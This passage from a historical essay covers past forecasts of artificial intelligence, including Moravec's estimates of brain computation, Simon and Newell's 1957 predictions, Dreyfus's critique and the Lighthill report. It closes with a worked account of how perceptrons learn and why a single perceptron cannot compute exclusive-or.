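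McCarthy was right about any program that already exists, because a slow computer with enough memory reaches the same answers as a fast one, only later. Researchers did eventually give slow demonstrations of parts of vision. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) mentions programs that could find objects in a cluttered heap after an hour or so on a 10-MIPS computer. But in 1976 nobody had a program that could do what McCarthy asked for a whole scene, however long it ran, so Moravec had overstated what people knew.

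The argument is much weaker if the computing power goes into finding the program, as Moravec's own work shows. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised 1978), he explained that his vehicle's program needed several minutes for each picture, and that he often had to run it on tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped. One trial therefore took hours. Ideas that might have improved the program a great deal, such as taking pictures closer together, would have slowed it by another factor of 10 or 100, so a trial would have taken days or weeks. With McCarthy's overnight method, a trial on thirty pictures at 32,000 seconds each would have taken eleven days on the new machine, with nobody else using it, and eight weeks on the old one. At eight weeks per trial, he could have made only six or seven attempts a year, so he would have had to be nearly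 right to begin with.

The gap between the computing needed to run a program and the computing needed to find it is much larger in a modern example. ResNet-152, a neural network from 2015, names the main object in a small photograph. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations for one picture and about 10¹⁹ for training the network. At one operation per instruction, the 1975 PDP-10 would need an hour and a half for the picture, though slow multiplication and fetching the weights from disk might stretch that to a day. McCarthy could therefore have had his demonstration, but the same computer would have needed about 176,000 years for the training. Later researchers found ways to train such networks with much less computation, yet even a thousandfold saving leaves 176 years. The training also used more than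 a million labelled photographs, and in 1975 getting one picture into a computer was a chore.

So the overnight demonstration was physically possible in 1976, and its absence shows that nobody had the program, as McCarthy said. It doesn't show that people could have found the program with the computers they had. A clever enough person might conceivably have written a good vision program by hand, without neural networks, but nobody has yet done so despite decades of trying. McCarthy's remark about the shortest path was consistent with all this, and he and Moravec would have had little to argue about if Moravec had made only his modest claim about experiments.

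### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec later noticed that AI researchers had hardly benefited from faster computers. By his account in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS. The laboratories used PDP-10s throughout the 1970s. In the early 1980s many groups bought DEC's VAX, which cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. By the middle of the decade individual researchers had workstations such as the Sun-3, which cost about $10,000 and also ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was just as fast. As computers got cheaper, the field bought more of them for more people, and Moravec added that the money available for each machine fell about as fast as the price of computing.

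The flat line needs some correction at both ends. Moravec credited the IBM 704 with a good fraction of a MIPS, but it ran at only about 0.04, so speeds rose considerably up to the mid-1960s. Speeds then rose fourfold, or about 5 percent a year, from the PDP-6 of 1964, at 0.25 MIPS, to the personal computer of 1990. Each researcher's share of computing power grew faster, because a Sun-3 had one user, while Moravec estimated in 1976 that time-sharing left each person about a tenth of a PDP-10. But for a long run at night on an otherwise empty machine, the available power changed very little in a quarter of a century.

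Part of the reason was money. Moravec thought that even if the field had pooled the few million dollars it spent on computers over several decades, it couldn't have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer. A smaller part was that McCarthy had taught generations of students they didn't need one. Attempts to build cheap special-purpose machines mostly wasted effort. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

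The economist Robin Hanson asked what exactly Moravec was claiming. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, Hanson (1998) argued that if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example with 1,000 researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and use $100,000 of computing. He assumed that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI arrives in year 20, when the ordinary workstation is fast enough. If the field fires seven-eighths of the researchers and spends the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 17. With only ten researchers left, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do the work, because much of it was trial and error and needed many attempts. This was a large concession from the leading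 advocate of computing power, since it meant that a shortage of people and ideas could also limit progress.

Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Moravec's evidence that AI improved once computers got faster came from chess, speech, handwriting and vision. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought a lack of computing power limited progress there, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec replied that these researchers had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought, and that intuition needed enormous amounts of both computing power and accumulated knowledge. As Hanson pointed out, faster computers don't obviously supply the knowledge.

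Because AI research stayed near 1 MIPS for so long, its lack of progress over those thirty years doesn't show that computing power wasn't the problem. If the shortfall was a factor of a million, a fourfold gain was too small to show much about whether more power would help.

Moravec's positive evidence came from the 1990s, when the speed of researchers' machines doubled every year and reached about 500 MIPS in 1998. At the end of the 1980s, for example, programs for reading printed text ran on computers of about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-written detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned everything that way. Faster computers could explain this progress, but better learning methods could explain it almost as well, and computers and learning methods both improved in this period.

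### How much a brain computes

By 1998 Moravec had redone the calculation and given up his guess about the layers of the brain. He now said the retina makes about a million detections of edges or movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

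The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. Moravec scaled by volume. His own figures for nerve cells, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, differ by a factor of only a thousand and would have given 10¹² instructions a second. In *Mind Children*, ten years earlier, he had scaled by the number of cells and got 10¹³. He defended the change to volume by arguing that evolution can make two small cells as easily as one large one, so a given volume of tissue should do about the same amount of work however many cells it contains.

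Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper along with Hanson, thought the retina was a poor guide because it is thin, flat and highly specialised. He preferred to scale by number of cells and concluded that Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too small, though by Sandberg's own reasoning it was too large. He also made a second estimate, which assumed that the brain's outer layer consists of about 10⁸ small columns of cells, each linked to 1 percent of the others, with 100 signals a second passing along each link. That makes 10¹⁶ signals a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure if each signal takes one instruction. Moravec, who had counted switching events himself in 1976, answered that this was not a useful way to measure computation.

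Moravec thought chess confirmed his estimate that the brain's computing power was about 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's power at chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since brains didn't evolve for chess, Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only about a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. But nobody has measured that fraction, so much the same explanation could fit other estimates. If the brain did 10¹³ operations a second, Deep Blue would have had a third of its power, and if it did 10¹⁶, about a three-thousandth.

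The most careful estimate so far is Carlsmith's, which drew on conversations with more than thirty experts. He gave most weight to working upwards from the brain's cells and connections, and less to scaling up from the retina. About 10¹⁴ signals cross the connections between nerve cells each second, and it is hard to decide how much arithmetic is needed to model each signal and the firing of each cell. For firing, a very simple model of each cell would take about 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain, and a detailed electrical model would take 10¹⁷, which he considered overkill. He found the whole range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

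Carlsmith's figures are all estimates of how much computing power would be enough with the right software. They set no minimum, so they can't refute McCarthy's belief that a 1-MIPS computer might be sufficient. But they do mean that anyone who held that belief had to suppose that programmers could outdo evolution's efficiency by a factor of between ten million and a hundred billion.

### Moravec's dates

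Moravec attached dates to his estimates, and enough time has passed to check most of them. The table gives computing power in operations per second.

| Forecast made | Power of a brain | What Moravec expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 10¹² | That much power for $1 million by about 1986 | It took until about 2000 |
| 1978 | about 10¹² | That much for $10 million by 2000, and "truly smart machines by 2010" | The hardware was roughly on time; the smart machines were not |
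| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Virginia Tech built the supercomputer for about $6 million by 2004; a $700 graphics card had the power in 2017 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer before 2030 | A $2,000 graphics card had the power in 2025 |

The first forecast failed because Moravec got the price of computing wrong. In 1976 he estimated that $1,000 would buy the parts for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and he expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years. By his own later account, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990. His 1988 and 1998 forecasts used prices from many decades and did very well. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast remarkably accurate. The 1998 forecast is more accurate than it looks, because $2,000 in 2025 is worth about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

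These successes depend on counting each of a graphics card's arithmetic operations as an ordinary instruction. A graphics card does the same simple calculation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits vision and neural networks but is useless for many other programs. An ordinary laptop's main processor runs at about 100,000 MIPS, which is still only a thousandth of the 1998 figure but equals the 100,000 PDP-10s that Moravec said in 1976 were needed to match human vision.

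Moravec gave separate dates for intelligence itself. In 1978 he supposed that machines able to think as well as people might begin to appear in ten years. The same year, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), he reached 2010 by a looser argument. Evolution, he argued, took about 300 million years for each step from the first nerve cell to the worm, from the worm to simple vertebrates, and from those to humans. Electronic switches had appeared by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so the next step was due thirty years later. It is hard to see why the intervals should match. He also admitted that the timing of the right programs was controversial.

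*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes a mock dialogue in which Moravec, in 1988, announces strong AI (AI as capable as people) for about 2010. Yudkowsky is right that the hardware arrived nearly on schedule and the intelligence didn't follow. But *Mind Children* gave 2010 only for the supercomputer, and put machines equal to humans about forty years off, in 2028. Gwern gives Moravec's date as roughly 2040, and neither year has come yet.

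Carlsmith's main criticism of such forecasts is that someone must find a humanlike program as well as build a computer able to run it, and training a program takes far more computation than running it. Moravec partly foresaw this. In 1998 he expected that supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, would do the learning and copy the results into each robot. That ratio is about right for ResNet-152. A machine that uses it to process one picture a second needs 10¹⁰ operations a second, and a machine a thousand times as fast could train the network in twelve days. The largest models since then have needed a ratio well above a thousand.

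Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, did include training in a forecast that drew on his estimates and centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that this no longer seems plausible, with most current forecasts falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Moravec's early forecasts, which also started from the brain, were too soon, partly because he left out the work of finding the program, while Cotra's was probably too late even though she included it.

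McCarthy thought that a billion PDP-10s might not be enough. At 1 MIPS each, they would do 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. A single chip of the kind used in AI data centres in 2026 does more than that and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Gwern observes that programs trained on such chips write and reason well, while robots remain clumsy. But McCarthy's doubt was about the ideas of 1976, and today's neural networks are trained by methods that AI laboratories did not have then.

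## Forecasts from 1957 to 1973 and what came of them

Moravec derived his dates from the price of computers, while earlier forecasters mostly relied on the programs they had just written. Herbert Simon made the best-known forecasts in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from playing. He also predicted that by then a computer would have discovered and proved an important new theorem, and written music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then be computer programs, or statements about what such programs are like.

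Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few, though each of the four predictions had a small success behind it. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he mentions a program that learned to tell an A from an O, another that played a fair game of checkers, and several that knew the rudiments of chess. The Logic Theorist found proofs, and Simon's group was also using it to predict how people solve problems. A computer at the University of Illinois had composed music in the style of Palestrina, and someone whose judgement Simon trusted found it interesting.

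He also had a theory about why the small successes would grow. These programs found answers by rules of thumb, without working through every possibility, and he thought people did the same. If so, intuition had already been explained, and "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit" it. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw repeated the forecasts about theorems and music and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the field's first serious critics, quoted the passage (*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus, 1965).

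### Fifty years of due dates

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the period's famous forecasts to their original sources and read them in context. Several come from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War. The table lists the main forecasts and the year by which each was supposed to come true.

| Who and when | What they expected | Due | What happened by December 2026 |
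|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | A minor one in 1996, the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Convincing imitations of Bach by the 1990s |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Never happened |
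| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 | Missed by decades |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed, and still untrue of much manual work |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Minsky died in 2016, before it happened |
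| Good, 1962 | A machine able to design much better machines | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | More probably than not, a machine far beyond any person at every intellectual activity | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Within a generation, or about 1997 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970, according to *Life* (he denied it) | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Missed |
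| Good, 1970 | A machine like the one he described in 1965 | 1984–2004 | Missed |

Good's central guess hardly changed between 1959 and 1962, going from 1979 to 1978, but by 1970 it had moved back to 1994.

Many writers date Simon's remark about "any work" to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. Simon added there that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services where people meet face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so Simon's qualification softens his forecast about jobs but not his technical claim. His list of jobs was a good one, though, because robots still do worst in rough surroundings.

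### The quotation in Life

The most extreme forecast in the table is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and that a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little hopeful and suggested fifteen years, but that all of them agreed such a machine was coming.

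Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also describes Shakey as able to lay planks across crevices on the moon, though the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

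However, nobody seems to have produced a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, which Muehlhauser was still looking for in 2016. Minsky's later claim to have been a cautious realist at the time also lacks support, since the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him expressing that view is from 1981. But three years before the article, Minsky had published a forecast of "a generation" under his own name, which is several times longer than three to eight years. On balance, the quotation is evidence about Darrach and shouldn't count as Minsky's forecast.

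### Were the famous forecasts typical?

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published the results in Nature in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said in more than 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

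Roughly three in four of these people therefore expected a longer wait than Simon had in 1960. Two years before the poll, *Life* had reported that every researcher foresaw a human-level machine and that fifteen years was a common guess, but fewer than a third of the respondents gave an answer near that. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents in the poll, against eleven other known forecasts from before 1980, and concludes that if the two disagree, the well-known quotations are the unusual ones.

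The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. This was a much better forecast than any in the table, although the choices were far apart and someone who meant 35 years may have ticked 50. The AI systems of 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, but robots are still clumsy, so whether these systems have the intelligence of an adult depends on how much weight one gives to physical skill.

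By 1972 the field had been through fifteen years of disappointments, so that year's poll doesn't show what researchers believed in 1960. Evidence for the earlier years is thinner. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early papers predicted no date, and people who expect slow progress have less reason to say so. In 1960 a study group for the US Air Force thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military value, which was not a pessimistic forecast.

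At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, doubted that computers could do much that resembled thinking, and McCarthy told him that his picture was almost completely false. Minsky then said he would bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal and was arguably the most eminent of the field's founders, said his own position was only a little more hopeful than Pierce's. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

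### Dreyfus and the undefended rook

Dreyfus wrote his critique for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where Newell had also worked. He was good at noticing where results fell short of announcements. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. In 1957, a machine that could read a page of print was forecast to be two years away. In 1959 the forecast was five years, and in 1963 an expert at Harvard saw no prospect of a machine that could handle varied type. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and the main result was a better understanding of how hard language is.

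Dreyfus thought that in each case researchers had quickly solved the easy part of a problem and assumed that steady progress would solve the rest. He compared them to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus's explanation starts from something a chess player said while thinking aloud for Simon's group. The player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, then worked out move by move how to attack it. Programs could do the second part, which Dreyfus called counting out, but he asked how the player did the first. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, people consider fewer than a hundred positions when thinking about a move, so the player can't have checked every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought that a player is dimly aware of the whole board at once, and that this awareness draws attention to the place that matters. If the player had been counting out unconsciously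 at great speed, it would be odd to stop there and work out the rest slowly and consciously.

The difficulty is worse outside games, because nobody can list in advance the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse race looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner, decides the race. A program can never finish examining every such possibility, but if it leaves them out, it will sometimes miss what a sensible person would notice.

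Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle only activities with explicit rules and limited possibilities, and that understanding language and recognising varied or distorted shapes would need a different kind of machine. Ordinary digital chips now do both, so he was wrong about the machine. But he was closer to the truth about the method when he wrote that people learn these skills from examples and then use them without appeal to rules, which fairly describes how a neural network is trained to do them.

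Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess. He said in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 Richard Greenblatt's program beat him. Thirty years later a computer beat the world champion, mostly by searching through possible moves.

Researchers answered Dreyfus with contempt more often than with arguments, though Seymour Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Muehlhauser expected the 1965 paper to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He reports that Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues, whose study of old predictions includes *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's artificial alchemy*, also credit Dreyfus with being right on many points. That verdict seems fair for what hand-written rules could do in the 1960s, which was mostly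 what Dreyfus had in mind.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI, so its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion from outside the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to people and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with several replies (*Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Some of the scientists he consulted were still making large promises, telling him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000.

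Lighthill found one general cause for the field's disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine the things a program knows grows far faster than the number of things. Suppose a program knows ten facts and has a rule that makes a new fact out of any two. It has 45 pairs to choose from at the first step. The result is an eleventh fact, so it has 55 pairs at the second step, then 66, 78 and 91. The number of possible five-step arguments is

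45 × 55 × 66 × 78 × 91 ≈ 1.2 billion.

A program that starts with ten facts and tries a thousand possible arguments a second will get through them in thirteen days. With 100 facts, there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ arguments, and the search takes 115 million years. On a computer a thousand times as fast, the program could handle 21 facts instead of ten in the same thirteen days.

This is what Lighthill meant when he wrote that the explosion rapidly cancels out any advantage from more powerful computers. His conclusion was awkward for Edinburgh, which was pressing the council for a PDP-10 like those the Americans had. He accepted that rules of thumb could limit the explosion, and praised DENDRAL, Feigenbaum's chemistry program, for doing so. But he pointed out that such rules are knowledge that people have worked out and put into the program, so he thought their success counted against the bolder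 hopes for machine intelligence.

The count is correct, and it is a strong argument against expecting a faster computer to make a program that combines facts blindly succeed. But it does not limit how well a program might learn to guess which combinations are worth trying. Lighthill had a low opinion of machine learning because the programs he saw could learn to recognise spoken words only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

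McCarthy noted in his review of the report that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill still forecast better than his correspondents did. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would develop a system able to learn for itself over a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. Some of his other judgements were too harsh. He thought machine reading of handwriting was completely out of reach, but in the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he also expected that within 25 years researchers would have stopped building general-purpose robots as a way of studying intelligence. Moravec, for one, was still doing so in 1997.

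The report badly damaged AI in Britain, where academics and the council lost confidence in the field for almost ten years. Meanwhile, the American laboratories got faster machines and kept most of their money, but they didn't produce a general intelligence either.

### How the ten-year predictions turned out

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, twenty-nine and a half years after Simon's deadline. It examined 200 million positions a second. An IBM 704 could have examined two or three, at the 16,000 instructions per position that Moravec gave for an ordinary chess program. Simon's group didn't think a program needed anything like Deep Blue's speed. If a person needs to examine fewer than a hundred positions to choose a move, a 704 could examine that many in a minute. The forecast therefore depended on finding rules of thumb for choosing which positions to examine, and nobody had found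 good enough ones by 1997.

The forecast about music is the hardest to judge, because critics don't agree on what counts as valuable music. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one by a program that the composer David Cope had written to imitate him, and one by a living musician. The audience took the program's piece for the real Bach. This was impressive imitation, but most people wouldn't call it valuable new music. The forecast about psychology failed. Many psychologists now write computer models of the mind, but most psychological theories are still in words.

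Depending on what counts as important, Simon's forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem either came true in 1996 or was still unmet in 2021. In October 1996 William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave his program EQP the Robbins conjecture, an old question about which axioms are enough to define the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP found a proof after eight days. *breakthrough in AI*, written at the time, described the problem as on the fringe between mathematics and logic, so it is doubtful that the proof meets Simon's standard of importance. In 2021, Mani wrote in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* that computers had yet to discover a major result unknown to mathematicians.

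The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day. Alpöge had steered the approach early on, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Simon's second prediction had come true fifty-nine years late, with a theorem whose importance was beyond dispute.

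In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 through 2025. Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. Lighthill had named theorem-proving as a field where the combinatorial explosion had defeated people's hopes.

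In September 1998 a philosopher asked Simon for the source of his chess prediction, in an exchange preserved as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. He was right that computers would do these things, but he had predicted they would do them within ten years, and that deadline would have misled anyone who planned around it.

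### Where the errors came from

Simon, Gelernter and, in 1967, Minsky all extrapolated from small problems. The clearest example is Gelernter, whose program proved elementary theorems in geometry. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described a similar mistake in machine translation. He wrote in about 1960 that researchers had solved a large number of problems rather easily and hadn't realised that the few remaining ones were the hard ones.

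In an online discussion, *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, one reader of the Dartmouth proposal concluded that it would have been rational in 1955 to believe AI was probably imminent. Computers had just taken over calculation, which people found difficult and paid others to do. If tasks are ranked by how hard they are for people, a machine that could play chess should easily be able to behave like a cat. Nobody yet had evidence that this ranking is nearly reversed for computers, a finding now known as Moravec's paradox.

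In 1962 Good said the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a human baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a little more. He put the price at between $50 million and $5 billion. His forecast relies on one insight and then on money for bigger machines, and it has aged rather well as an account of the route. But he had no way to predict when the insight would come, and his date of 1978 was a guess. McCarthy had the same difficulty, which led to his range of five to five hundred years. Muehlhauser found that range in a 1977 article, alongside an early form of the Einstein recipe that included McCarthy's instruction that "you want the Einsteins first". The recipe was therefore in print before Reddy's 1988 speech.

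There is little about hardware in the other early forecasts. In 1961 Minsky doubted, but did not rule out, that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. His narrower forecast, about reading print, was more sensible. A fast reader takes in about 25 letters a second. At that rate the 704, which did 40,000 additions a second, could do about 1,600 for each letter, and that might be enough to match clean letters in a single typeface. Shannon observed in 1963 that computers could simulate at most a few thousand nerve cells, while the brain had billions. He added that even with billions of parts, nobody would know how to connect them.

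Muehlhauser's collection includes only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power. Forecasters who relied on these trends were roughly right about when the hardware would arrive, as Moravec's dates show, but they had to guess about the programs.

The early record doesn't support a general rule that people expect too much from AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of recent predictions and found that most had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These forecasts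 were easier than Simon's in one respect, because they concerned systems that already worked and were improving along measurable trends. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had expected AI models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent in September of that year.

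## What the perceptron theorems prove about larger networks

Simon and Gelernter assumed that methods which worked on small problems would keep working on larger ones. Minsky and Papert proved that this assumption fails for some tasks on one kind of machine, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. Their theorems concern how big a perceptron must be, and how long it must train, as its task gets larger. They help show whether faster computers alone would have been enough for the neural networks of the 1960s.

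### How a perceptron decides and learns

A perceptron adds up evidence. Each of its inputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ is 0 or 1 and has a weight, a number that may be negative. The perceptron answers 1 if

w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0

and 0 otherwise. The extra weight w₀ is in the sum whatever the inputs are, so it sets how much evidence the machine needs before it answers 1. In Rosenblatt's designs the inputs usually came from a layer of fixed units, each wired to a few points of a picture, and learning changed only the weights in the final sum.

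The perceptron learns from one example at a time. After a correct answer, its weights don't change. If it answers 0 when it should answer 1, it adds 1 to w₀ and to the weight of every input that was on. If it answers 1 when it should answer 0, it subtracts 1 from those weights.

Suppose a perceptron with two inputs has to learn OR, which is 1 when at least one input is on. All its weights start at 0, and it goes through the cases 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order, again and again. It makes four mistakes:

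| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Sum | Answer given | Right answer | New weights w₀, w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

The sum is now x₁ + x₂, which is above 0 exactly when at least one input is on, so the weights never change again. With the same procedure, the perceptron makes ten mistakes while learning AND and ends with the sum −2 + 2x₁ + x₂.

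Mathematicians proved in the early 1960s that this rule always finishes if some set of weights gets every example right. Their result, the convergence theorem, also limits the perceptron to at most (L/γ)² mistakes. Here L is the length of the longest example, treated as an arrow, and γ is the smallest margin by which the successful weights get any example right, once they are scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

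The proof sets a lower and an upper bound on the length of the weights. Each correction moves them at least γ in the direction of the good weights, so after m mistakes their length is at least mγ. The machine makes a mistake only when the correction points at right angles to its current weights or against them, so each correction adds at most L² to the square of their length. After m mistakes, their length is therefore at most L√m. Both bounds can hold only if mγ ≤ L√m, or m ≤ (L/γ)². For OR, L² is 3 and the best γ is 1/3, so the limit is 27 mistakes.

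If no weights get every example right, the rule keeps changing them forever. The theorem also covers only the examples in the training set, so a perceptron that has learned them all may still be wrong about a new one. And γ can be so small that the theorem's limit is too large to be useful. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called it vacuous to cite the theorem as assurance that a machine will eventually learn, because a machine that tried every possible setting of its weights would eventually learn too. They wanted to know how much faster the rule was than this exhaustive search.

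### The exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. To compute it, a perceptron would need weights that meet four conditions:

- both inputs off: w₀ ≤ 0
- only the first on: w₀ + w₁ > 0
- only the second on: w₀ + w₂ > 0
- both on: w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0. Since w₀ is not positive, w₀ + w₁ + w₂ is also above 0. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four.

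The XOR result was a preliminary example in *Perceptrons*, though people often describe it as the book's main finding. A single extra unit that switches on when both inputs are on solves the problem, because x₁ + x₂ − 2 × (both on) is above 0 only when exactly one input is on. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of such units, so a perceptron with the right ones could compute XOR. The more important questions were how many units a harder task would require and how much of the picture each unit would need as input.

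### The order of a question

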